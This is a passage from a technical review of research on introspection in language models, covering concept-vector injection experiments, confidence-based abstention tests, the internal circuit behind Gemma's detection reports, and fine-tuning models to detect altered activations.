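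Locating an injection may also be easy for a network. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence, one of nine, from the activations at the point where the model answers. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Before any training, when the weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its labels.

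Attention therefore carries a trace of the altered sentence forward even in an untrained network, and training enables the model to use that trace to answer. The model can do this without post-training, whereas success in Lindsey's test seems to depend on it. Rubin and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the same information as the probe. But if a simple classifier can find the sentence, the model may need only a short computation to find it too, so its success is weak evidence that it could report anything else about its processing.

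### How strong the injection was

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, told Llama 3.1 8B that they had injected a thought and asked how strong the injection was. The options were weak (1 to 5), moderate (5 to 10), strong (10 to 15) and very strong (15 or more), so guessing would be right 25% of the time. At the best combination of layer, strength and type of vector, Llama was right 70% of the time. They concluded that the model can reliably classify strength even though it seldom names the injected concept.

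The 70% is much weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used only strengths 4, 9 and 16, and the best combination always used 9, so the right answer was always "moderate". A model that always said "moderate" would have scored 100% at that strength and zero at the other two. Over all combinations, Llama was right 18.3% of the time, which is below chance, though incoherent answers counted as wrong and may explain some of the shortfall. To show that Llama is sensitive to strength, the researchers would have to report how often it gives each answer at each strength, because if it says "moderate" as often at 4 and 16 as at 9, it is not detecting strength.

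Llama's other results depended heavily on the wording of the question. With Lindsey's prompt, it detected and named the concept 20% of the time at the best setting, but only 3.3% over all settings. When it had to choose between the statement "I have injected a thought about" the concept and the opposite statement, its best score was 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When it had to pick the concept from a list of ten, its best score was 18.2%. When the researchers injected two concepts at once, it never named both, and it never chose "2" when asked how many there were. The study used only ten concepts, so each best rate comes from few trials.

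### Acting on confidence

In experiments modelled on animal research, models make choices instead of answering questions about their internal states. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on an earlier set of questions. It can then answer each new question or delegate it to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's score, so the model does best by delegating the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already recorded how the model answered each question when it could not delegate.

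A model could also delegate questions that would look difficult to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length, human difficulty ratings and similar cues, then measured how well the model's earlier success on a question predicted whether it delegated that question. The correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, so earlier success explained at most 9% of the remaining variation. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model when he replaced earlier success with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers.

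Visible cues often predicted delegation at least as well, and many models misused them. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets. Ackerman also ruled out one form of response competition by showing that models could still succeed when they chose only between answering and delegating, so that the possible answers didn't compete for the same token.

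In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong, and has to answer again without seeing its first answer. To change its answer on purpose, it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared this with a version in which the model is told only that its response was lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the increase was at most about half of what it should have been. Some may have been picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed his checks for such strategies on both sets of questions.

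Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also changed a model's confidence from outside. Their study had four phases:

1. Models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the researchers recorded how much probability each model gave to its answer.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
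3. The researchers altered activations that represent confidence and measured how often the model abstained.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold.

In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. In the second, it could abstain, and it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first phase predicted its abstentions much better than the difficulty of the questions did. But its accuracy rose by only about five percentage points when it skipped more than half of the questions, so it was not very good at choosing which ones to skip.

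For the third phase, the researchers made a steering vector by subtracting Gemma 3 27B's average activation on low-confidence questions from its average on high-confidence ones. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, on 66.5% when they subtracted the vector at the highest strength, and on 7.0% when they added it at the highest strength. Between these two extremes, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Silencing the pulvinar in monkeys likewise changed how often they opted out more than how well they performed.

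The vector may partly encode the choice to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers sorted questions by the gap between Gemma's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. They estimate that 67% of the effect came through a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the behaviour they wanted to explain. Their prompt also suggested that some questions might have no correct option, so a model could abstain because it judged all four options wrong, not because it was unsure.

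In the fourth phase, GPT-4o used its confidence but did not follow the thresholds exactly. Ignoring a small correction for difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

T₅₀ ≈ 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, but a model that followed the instruction exactly would not start to abstain until the threshold reached 80%.

These studies test confidence rather than tamper detection. Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's activations, but they measured whether it acted on the altered confidence, not whether it noticed the alteration. Gemma behaved as if the confidence were its own, which is the opposite of what a tamper-detection test looks for. Success at detecting tampering also may not carry over to confidence tasks, or vice versa. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano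 and Ackerman trained a small model to detect every injected vector and found little transfer to other metacognitive tasks.

### Recovering without being asked

Models sometimes correct themselves under steering without being told about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain ordinary things while adding an unrelated feature at every token of the answer. For example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It described standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation that was mostly about probability.

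Llama restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. The other four models recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart, so the steering caused the restarts. But a model could restart because it detects the steering or because it detects that the text it has written is off topic.

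To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of steered answers into new conversations without steering and let Llama continue. Llama restarted in 7% to 13.5% of these conversations, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in the matched comparison. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The written text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering, if anything, hinders it. By Lindsey's internality condition, a restart is not evidence that the model noticed anything inside itself.

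Steering continues after Llama restarts its answer, so the researchers also tested what keeps the answer on topic. In 447 cases where Llama recovered, they scored the relevance of continuations written under steering. The average was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage taken from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 for what Llama wrote after restarting. They conclude that on-topic text explains about half of the improvement, and that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that resists the steering. Selection could also contribute, because a case counted as a recovery only if the last attempt was better than the first, and the other continuations did not have to meet this condition.

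McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Holding these at zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing comparable random features did not reduce recoveries. This shows that the features contribute to restarts, but a model that proofreads its own text would need such features too.

### An opt-out test for tampering

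An opt-out test could measure whether a model acts on the effects of tampering, without asking the model about tampering. The following design is an illustration with invented numbers.

The model answers easy and hard questions with four options each. On half of the trials, the experimenter adds a vector that makes a wrong answer more likely while the model reads the question, and stops adding it before the model responds. As in Hampton's experiment with monkeys, the model must answer on forced trials and can decline on free ones, but only before it sees the options. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining earns nothing.

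Suppose the model knows the answer to 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and the alteration halves both figures. Without the alteration, it will get 85% of easy questions right on forced trials, counting lucky guesses. The table gives the other cases, with three explanations of why the model declines.

| Trials | Accuracy when forced | Self-monitoring: declines / accuracy when it answers | Question difficulty: the same | General disruption: the same |
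|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, unaltered | 85% | 10% / 92% | 10% / 85% | 10% / 85% |
| Easy, altered | 55% | 30% / 68% | 10% / 55% | 30% / 55% |
| Hard, unaltered | 55% | 30% / 68% | 30% / 55% | 10% / 55% |
| Hard, altered | 40% | 40% / 50% | 30% / 40% | 30% / 40% |

The self-monitoring model declines half of the questions it doesn't know and none of those it knows. In every row, its accuracy is therefore higher on the questions it chooses to answer than on forced trials. A model that relies on apparent difficulty declines questions that look hard, regardless of the alteration. A generally disrupted model declines more under alteration, but not specifically when it would be wrong. On altered easy questions, the disrupted model declines as often as the self-monitoring model, so an increase in declining isn't enough to show self-monitoring.

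The experimenter has to compare accuracies within each row. If the unaltered easy and hard questions are combined, the model that decides whether to answer based on difficulty scores 70% when forced to answer and about 72% when it chooses to, even though it isn't monitoring its own state. With 500 forced and 500 free trials per row, the 13-point gap expected from self-monitoring on altered easy questions would be nearly four standard errors.

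Some models may decline too rarely or too often for the test to work. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Eight models withdrew wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than right ones. Five kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although nearly all were right. An experimenter would therefore have to adjust the points beforehand until the model declined some questions and answered others.

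Even the self-monitoring pattern, in which the model declines altered easy questions exactly as often as unaltered hard ones, would show only that the model tracks whether it can answer. To find out whether it can tell the two apart, the experimenter could offer to rerun the question without any alteration and deduct 0.2 points for the rerun. On average, answering earns 0.10 points on either kind of question, while a rerun earns a net 0.50 on altered easy questions and loses a net 0.10 on unaltered hard ones. A model that asks for reruns mainly on altered trials has some information about the cause of its difficulty. It might infer the cause by noticing that it is unsure about a question that looks easy, but this inference still requires information about its own state.

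The alteration could also directly change the model's decision to decline, as the confidence vector did in Gemma. The experimenter should therefore use several vectors that lower accuracy, along with others of the same length that leave it unchanged. A model that monitors its performance should not decline more often under the second group.

No published study appears to have run this test. The third phase of the study by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest, because it altered the model's activations and let it abstain. But the steering vector targeted confidence itself, and Gemma could always abstain while steered, so there is no measure of its accuracy when steered and required to answer for comparison.

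## What happens inside the network when an alteration is detected

A model's answer can show that an injection had an effect, but not how the injection led to a "yes". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced the route inside Gemma 3 27B, mostly injecting concept vectors at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4. Gemma still reported injections at a moderate rate, without false alarms, when a prompt rewarded detection but penalized naming any concept, so a tendency to talk about the injected concept doesn't explain its reports. A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes Gemma say yes.

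### Testing for a single "yes" direction

Macar and colleagues divided their 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. The difference between the average vectors of the two groups gave them a direction d, which they scaled to length one. They then wrote each concept vector v as

v = (v·d)d + r,

where r is everything in v that is perpendicular to d. If only d mattered, giving a detected concept the d-component of an undetected one should make it as hard to detect as the undetected concepts, while swapping r should change nothing.

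| Concepts | Detection rate unchanged | After swapping the d-component | After swapping r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Usually missed | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap closed a little under half of the gap between the groups, so both parts matter about equally. When the researchers repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection in a regression, swapping r mattered more than swapping the component along that direction.

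The swaps don't rule out detection along a single direction, because the relevant direction might not be one of the two tested. Injecting opposite vectors is a stricter test. For 23.3% of pairs of usually detected concepts, Gemma detected both the difference between the two vectors and its negative, which a threshold along a single direction does not allow. A detector that responds to large values of either sign could still do this with one direction. But when the researchers removed d from the detected concepts and extracted three more perpendicular directions, each also triggered detection. One contrasted casual with formal language, another concrete with abstract concepts, and the third emotions with careers.

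### From evidence to a suppressed "no"

To find where the network uses this information, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average output without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected trial into a control trial.

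They then examined the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features suggested a two-stage mechanism.

In the layers just after the injection, the added vector activates many features that the paper calls evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in the direction that feature responds to. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. There are hundreds of thousands of these features, and each contributes little to detection.

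The evidence carriers suppress a much smaller set of features, called gates, in layers 45 to 61, which promote the answer "no". The most important gate, in layer 45, is most active on ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "say no" or "oh no". The gates are active when nothing has been injected, and Gemma denies detecting anything. An injection reduces their activity, so Gemma can answer yes.

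The top gate's activity falls whether the experimenter adds a concept vector or subtracts it. One feature could not produce this pattern directly from the injected vector, because a feature responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, which only rises or only falls as the strength increases. Two evidence carriers are enough in a simplified example. If s is the strength, let

e₁ = max(0, s), e₂ = max(0, −s), gate = max(0, 3 − e₁ − e₂).

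The gate is 3 without an injection, 1 when s is 2 or −2, and 0 when s is at least 3 in either direction. Gemma seems to do something similar with far more features, which would explain how it can detect both a vector and its opposite.

Rescaling could also contribute to this pattern. Before each MLP, the network rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so adding a long vector in any direction shrinks everything else in the stream. But the base model also rescales its activations, and its top gate shows the pattern much more weakly.

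### Testing the circuit

The researchers tested each stage by changing features on injected trials to their control values, or the reverse.

| Features | Change | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | Reset to control values on injected trials | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| The same gates | Set to injected values on control trials | Rose to at most 25.1% |
| 200 features that most promote "yes" | Reset to control values on injected trials | Hardly changed |
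| About 441,000 evidence carriers | Reset to control values on injected trials | Fell from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| The same carriers | Set to injected values on control trials | Rose to about 10.5% |

The paper uses "ablating" a gate to mean resetting it to its value without an injection. The injection had reduced the gates' activity, so resetting them brings back the default "no" and detection drops to 10.1%. Ablation usually means switching a component off, which should raise detection here because the gates promote "no". One sentence in the paper describes the gates as suppressing the default response, but its measurements imply that they produce it.

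The researchers chose the gates because they promote "no", so it is unsurprising that restoring them produces more denials. The more informative findings are that an injection suppresses the gates and that fewer than 200 features account for most of the effect. The "yes" features had no effect, which suggests that Gemma says yes mainly because the injection suppresses the gates, and not because it promotes "yes".

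The researchers likewise selected evidence carriers partly for pointing against the gates. Resetting these carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity for six example concepts, while resetting features with little connection to the gate left it almost unchanged. They also checked the circuit with a method that does not begin by selecting gates. It divides the effect of the strength s on an output L among the features of a layer:

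∂L/∂s ≈ Σ (∂L/∂Aᵢ)(∂Aᵢ/∂s).

Here Aᵢ is the activity of feature i. The first factor measures how much the feature affects the output, and the second measures how much the injection affects the feature. A feature scores highly only if both are large. For "bread", the same gate in layer 45 stood out, and features for food were among those feeding into the circuit.

The top gate's activity correlates strongly with injection strength (−0.851) but only weakly with detection (−0.228), so on its own it accounts for about 5% of the variation in which concepts Gemma detects. The injection also suppresses this gate for concepts that Gemma misses, such as "monuments", though somewhat less than for concepts it detects.

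### What attention contributes

Zou and colleagues object that transcoders only approximate the model, and that the Gemma study uses another language model to grade the answers. In their own task, the model must locate an injection among ten tokens, and they read its answer directly from the logits. They looked for the mechanism in attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each gather information from earlier tokens.

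In each of three models, the researchers found 32 attention heads in the middle layers, 3% to 4% of all heads, that affect whether the model reports any position. They call these "gate heads", which are different components from Gemma's gate features. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position the model reports. To separate the two roles, the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%. When the researchers restored the gate heads' normal outputs during an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even if the router heads still carried the location information.

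In Gemma, by contrast, Macar and colleagues found no individual head that mattered much, and disabling even a whole attention layer had little effect. This is probably because the tasks differed. When the injection covers only one earlier token, attention has to carry the information to the position where the model answers. If the injection also covers that position, an MLP can process it there directly.

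Zou and colleagues also found a possible reason why models miss some concepts. Injecting the concepts that models located well changed the attention keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as injecting the others, but the gate heads' queries responded to those changes 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. A missed injection may therefore disturb the network almost as much as a detected one, but in a direction these heads respond to less.

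### Why naming takes a different route

Naming a concept can be simpler than detecting an injection. A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, and the last layers can turn the vector into output almost directly. To detect an injection, the network has to convert hundreds of different vectors into the same answer.

To measure naming separately from detection, Macar and colleagues began Gemma's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Resetting the gates, which cut detection by about three-quarters, reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the evidence carriers reduced it more, to 38.3%, which is expected if many of them carry information about particular concepts. Detection and naming therefore overlap, but Gemma can still name many concepts when the gates block detection.

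An Anthropic study from July 2026 examines naming in more detail. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer at the same and later tokens, averaged over a thousand texts:

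J = average of ∂h_last/∂h_ℓ, logits = U · norm(Jh_ℓ).

The Jacobian lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h_ℓ unchanged.

The researchers took concept vectors made with Lindsey's "Tell me about" recipe and split each into a combination of 16 word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance but produced nearly all of its effect on naming. When the researchers injected only the word-direction part into the user's message, Claude named the concept nearly as often as with a pure word direction. Injecting the remainder seldom led Claude to name the concept, even at several times the strength. The remainder had almost no effect when the researchers also clamped the relevant word directions to their normal values,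 which kept later layers from reconstructing the concept in those directions.

The researchers had written a claim of detection into Claude's reply, so these results are about naming the injected concept, not detecting the injection. But the results suggest why a model might detect an injection it cannot name. Most of a concept vector lies outside the part that supports naming, and the rest of the vector could still disturb the network.

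A wrong name may not be simply made up. Without an injection, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant", and the lens already showed "elephant" while Claude was reading the question. The answer may have reflected something present in Claude's activations, although nobody had injected it. Claude may just as well have been preparing a default answer to a question it could anticipate.

### Where the ability arises in training

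Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that the word representations are already present before post-training. The ability to detect injections is absent at that stage, since the base version of Gemma claimed an injection about as often on injected trials as on control trials (42.3%).

The researcher who failed to reproduce Lindsey's result in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* asked which part of post-training produces the ability. Macar and colleagues could investigate this in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo still gave many false alarms and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains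 on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before this training, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the copy does.

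To find out which part of DPO mattered, the researchers trained the supervised version of OLMo themselves on 5,000 pairs.

| Further training | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
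| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |

The comparison between a better and a worse answer therefore seems to matter more than exposure to good answers. The topic mattered less, as training on pairs from a single area, such as mathematics or code, also produced positive scores. When the researchers applied DPO to Gemma's base model, however, the difference reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 in Google's finished version, so preference training does not fully explain Gemma's result. They did not find out why preference training has this effect.

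The supervised model's negative scores mean that it claimed an injection less often when there was one than when there was none. Incoherent answers count as denials, which may explain part of this. Another possible explanation is the proposal in *Introspection or entropy?* that injections weaken whatever answer a model favours. If so, a model inclined to say yes would score below zero, an undecided one near zero, and one that firmly says no above zero. Preference training might then have made OLMo firmly inclined to say no, which injections would weaken, without giving it any new ability to recognize them. The suppression of Gemma's gates would also fit this account.

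### Removing the refusal direction

Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests and to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues suspected that this training keeps models from reporting some of the injections they detect. They found Gemma's refusal direction at each layer by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, then removed much of that direction while the model ran. They chose how much to remove at each layer based on how well the model answered harmful requests, not how well it detected injections.

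At strength 2, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections that Gemma both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. With equal numbers of injected and control trials, Gemma would be right 78% of the time, up from 55%.

Sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) help separate better detection from greater willingness to report. The original model's values depend on how many control trials produced no false alarms, so the table shows results for two assumed numbers, each with the log-linear correction.

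| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, assuming 0 of 100 control trials | 10.8% | 0% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Original, assuming 0 of 1,000 control trials | 10.8% | 0% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The criterion falls sharply under either assumption, so the modified model reports an injection on much less evidence. Sensitivity may have risen or fallen, and would be the same in both models if the original's true false-alarm rate were about 0.12%, or one in 850. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 2,500 control trials without a false alarm. The wording of the prompt could also affect the result. The 0% rate comes from prompts that number the trial from 1 to 10, and the researchers found that "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim a thought about apples.

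The network's internal behavior also fits a change in willingness, since layer 45 remained the most important and the top gate still responded to injections in the same way. The extra reports were also informative, as Gemma named the right concept in about 38% of its detections after the change, compared with 43% before.

The 63.8% is also hard to explain by a weakened "no" alone, which would at most make "yes" as likely as "no". Something about the injection must also favour "yes", or the modified model must tend towards "yes" once the gates are suppressed.

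Removing the refusal direction also increased the difference between hits and false alarms at some settings in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The improvement varied by model, and at strength 2 it was negligible on average in OLMo. Removing a random direction of the same size generally did not help. These tests estimated detection from logits and used only ten control trials per setting.

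The researchers also used DPO to train five models to prefer answers that affirmed having internal states over answers that denied them. The version with the most consistent results used answers that affirmed only some functional counterpart to human feelings. At strength 2, it improved detection in all five models, raising hits while keeping false alarms near zero. Training for an emotional style sharply raised false alarms, and training for cautious wording had no effect. These results suggest that models fail to report some alterations partly because they have learned to deny having internal states, and not just because they are generally reluctant to sound expressive.

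### What a circuit can settle

The circuit is good evidence that Gemma's reports don't just come from vectors that happen to point towards "yes", because it has several steps and combines information from many directions. But it does not show a second-order process, which Singh and colleagues require for introspection. A feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite" would presumably also respond to a passage about granite. The gates also respond to ordinary text that leads up to a "no". None of these features has a label that refers to the model's own activations, although labels based on the texts that activate a feature might miss such a role.

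Another experiment suggests the network computes something like surprise. When Macar and colleagues steered Gemma along d at layer 37 while it answered ordinary prompts, its answers sounded more assertive but no more surprised. They then calculated the corresponding direction from activations at layer 45, after the network had processed the injections. Steering along it made the answers sound considerably more surprised. The intervening layers therefore seem to add a signal that something is unexpected, but unexpected text could also produce such a signal.

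A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* sees a parallel with refusals. In the commenter's experiments on Qwen3 8B, a normally inactive attention head became active in response to harmful content and triggered a refusal. Gemma's gates, by contrast, are active by default, and an injection suppresses them. In both cases, post-training may have connected information the model already had to a new kind of answer. If so, the model may be able to report injections without any mechanism specifically for self-monitoring.

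Zou and colleagues set a lower bar. They count detecting an internally caused change as introspective access if the report depends on that change, the influence runs inside the network, and the change does not translate directly into the answer. Gemma's circuit arguably meets this standard, because the gates lie between the injected concept and the report.

Singh and colleagues ran "gaslight" trials, which manipulate only the prompt. Recording the gates during these trials would help determine what the gates respond to. If repeated sentences about rivers suppress the same gates as a "rivers" vector does, the circuit detects out-of-place content whatever its source. If the gates stay active, another mechanism must produce any false reports on those trials, and the circuit may be more specific to altered activations than Gemma's answers suggest.

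## Training models to detect alterations

Preference training seems to give models some ability to report injections, although it isn't designed to. Lindsey suggested that light training for introspection might remove the differences between models, and several groups have since tried training models to introspect. These models detect injections far more reliably than models without such training, but it is less clear what the training has taught them.

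### How the training works

The experimenter builds two kinds of example from the same prompts. In one, they inject a concept vector while the model reads the prompt, and the target answer reports an injected thought about that concept. In the other, they inject nothing, and the target answer is a denial. Training lowers

−log p(target answer | prompt, injection).

Because the text is the same in both kinds of example, the model can do well on both only by using something the injection changed. The experimenter then tests the model on concepts whose vectors never appeared in training, to check that it has not just memorized particular vectors.

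Most of these studies freeze the original weights and train a small addition called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + sBA, where s is a constant and B and A are thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 32 have about 262,000 in total.

Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek 7B this way. He injected each vector only at the last token before the answer, so the model had to carry the information forward. Before training, the model reported only 3 of 240 injections and usually replied that an AI language model cannot detect thoughts. After training, it detected 95% of injections of new concepts at every strength he tried. It both detected the injection and named the concept 85% of the time at the lowest strength, but only 55% of the time at the highest, where it tended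 to get stuck repeating "I detect".

He also found no false alarms in 60 control trials, one for each concept. But nothing is injected in a control trial, so the trials for "volcano" and "octopus" differ only in the wording of the question and random sampling. The 60 trials are therefore less varied than they may appear.

In an expanded version of the work, Rivera and Africa (2026) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They added harder examples, such as random vectors of the same length as a concept vector, where the correct answer was that nothing had been injected. Half of the training data was ordinary instructions, included to preserve the models' other abilities. Results varied widely between models, for reasons the researchers do not fully understand. Qwen2.5 32B did best, while Llama 8B detected only 43% of injections and DeepSeek was also among the weaker models.

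*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a much smaller change to Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained a single vector of 5,376 numbers and added it to the output of one MLP on every trial. Adding it at layer 29 worked best.

Thompson and colleagues trained adapters for the same model under stricter conditions. They injected vectors at strength 1, stopped injecting before the model answered, and asked about detection and naming in separate prompts. They combined 20 explanations of the experiment with 20 instructions, some of which replaced "yes" and "no" with pairs such as "east" and "west". They also recalculated the concept vectors every 50 training steps, because training can change how a model represents a concept.

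| Study | Model | Trained part | Training concepts | Detection of new concepts | Correct naming of new concepts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera | DeepSeek 7B | Adapter | 40 | 95% | 70% | 0 of 60 |
| Rivera and Africa | Qwen2.5 32B | Adapter | 500 | 95.5% | 71.2% | None |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | One vector | 400 | Up 74.7 points | Up 54.7 points, counting only detected injections | None |
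| Thompson and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Adapter | 300 | 100% | 84.6% | None |

### An existing ability or a new detector

The single vector is the best evidence that training can draw out an ability the model already has. The vector is the same on injected and control trials, so the ability to tell them apart must come from the rest of the network, which training left unchanged.

Part of the gain probably comes from a greater willingness to say yes, since the vector promotes "yes" in the middle layers and suppresses the most important of the gates that normally produce Gemma's "no". A lower threshold could explain the full 74.7-point rise in detection, with no change in sensitivity, only if Gemma's original false-alarm rate was about one in 500,000 or lower. This assumes that the false-alarm rate is now 1% and that the evidence follows the normal distributions of signal detection theory.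 A rate that low couldn't be established by counting answers, but the logits on control trials would show whether it is plausible.

Adapters can change the computation itself, so their results are harder to interpret. Rivera and Africa examined how an injected vector v changes the activations at the last layer, before and after training. They approximated the change as

Δ ≈ Av + b,

where A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. For new concepts, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.83 in the trained model and 0.79 in the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original model therefore already carried injected vectors forward in a regular way. But the two models carried them in different directions. When the researchers inserted the change predicted for the original model into the trained one, it did not report an injection, whereas the change predicted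 for the trained model did trigger a report. They conclude that training redirected an existing computation.

That computation now transforms many different concept vectors so that they favour "yes". The raw vector for "anger" hardly affected the scores for "Yes" and "No", but the transformed one strongly raised the "Yes" score and lowered the "No" score. In untrained Gemma, by contrast, the evidence suggested that detection did not depend on a single direction. Injecting negated vectors, which reverse Av, would be an easy way to compare the two models. If the trained model never detected them, it would have learned something simpler than the original circuit, which sometimes detects both a vector and its opposite.

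Rivera and Africa also explain why such a detector should be easy to learn. Suppose the activation h at the injection point normally varies around a mean μ, with covariance Σ. The best test for an added vector v is then the score

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

This subtracts what the prompt would normally produce, gives less weight to directions that normally vary a lot, and measures how far the remainder extends along v. At injection strength α, the sensitivity is d' = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), so doubling the strength doubles d'.

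Detection rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2, and the researchers take this sharp rise as confirmation. But the formula doesn't fit these figures closely. When fitted to the two higher rates, it predicts about 29% detection at strength 0.5 and 10% false alarms, while the researchers found neither. The trained model seems to need a sharper, nonlinear step as well.

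Results from smaller models suggest that training can also give a model an ability it lacked. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over layers and injection strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, to 60.6%. The model had to choose a sentence, so a reluctance to report injections can't explain its low starting score. Its activations may already have contained a trace of the injection before training, since Rubin and colleagues could find an altered sentence from the activations of a network with random weights. If so, training taught the model to use that trace.

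The gains were smaller in larger models. The average rose from 14.4% to 34.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 16.8% to 28.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both models already scored 100% at their best settings before training, so training mainly widened the range of settings where they succeeded.

Training on random vectors helped much less, raising the smallest model's score only to 14.9%, although a model should be able to learn a general detector of disturbances from random vectors too. Zou and colleagues also found that untrained models rarely locate random vectors. Together, these results suggest that training builds on directions the network already uses. The comparison is less informative for the 3-billion-parameter model, because its reported scores are identical before and after training on random vectors, so that training may have had no effect.

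### Transfer to other forms of self-monitoring

In the animal experiments, monkeys that had learned to bet on perceptual tests later bet sensibly on memory tests. A model's success on held-out concepts is weaker transfer, closer to the dolphin succeeding with new tones in the same task. If the model had learned to monitor its internal states more generally, training on injections should also help it with different tasks that depend on those states.

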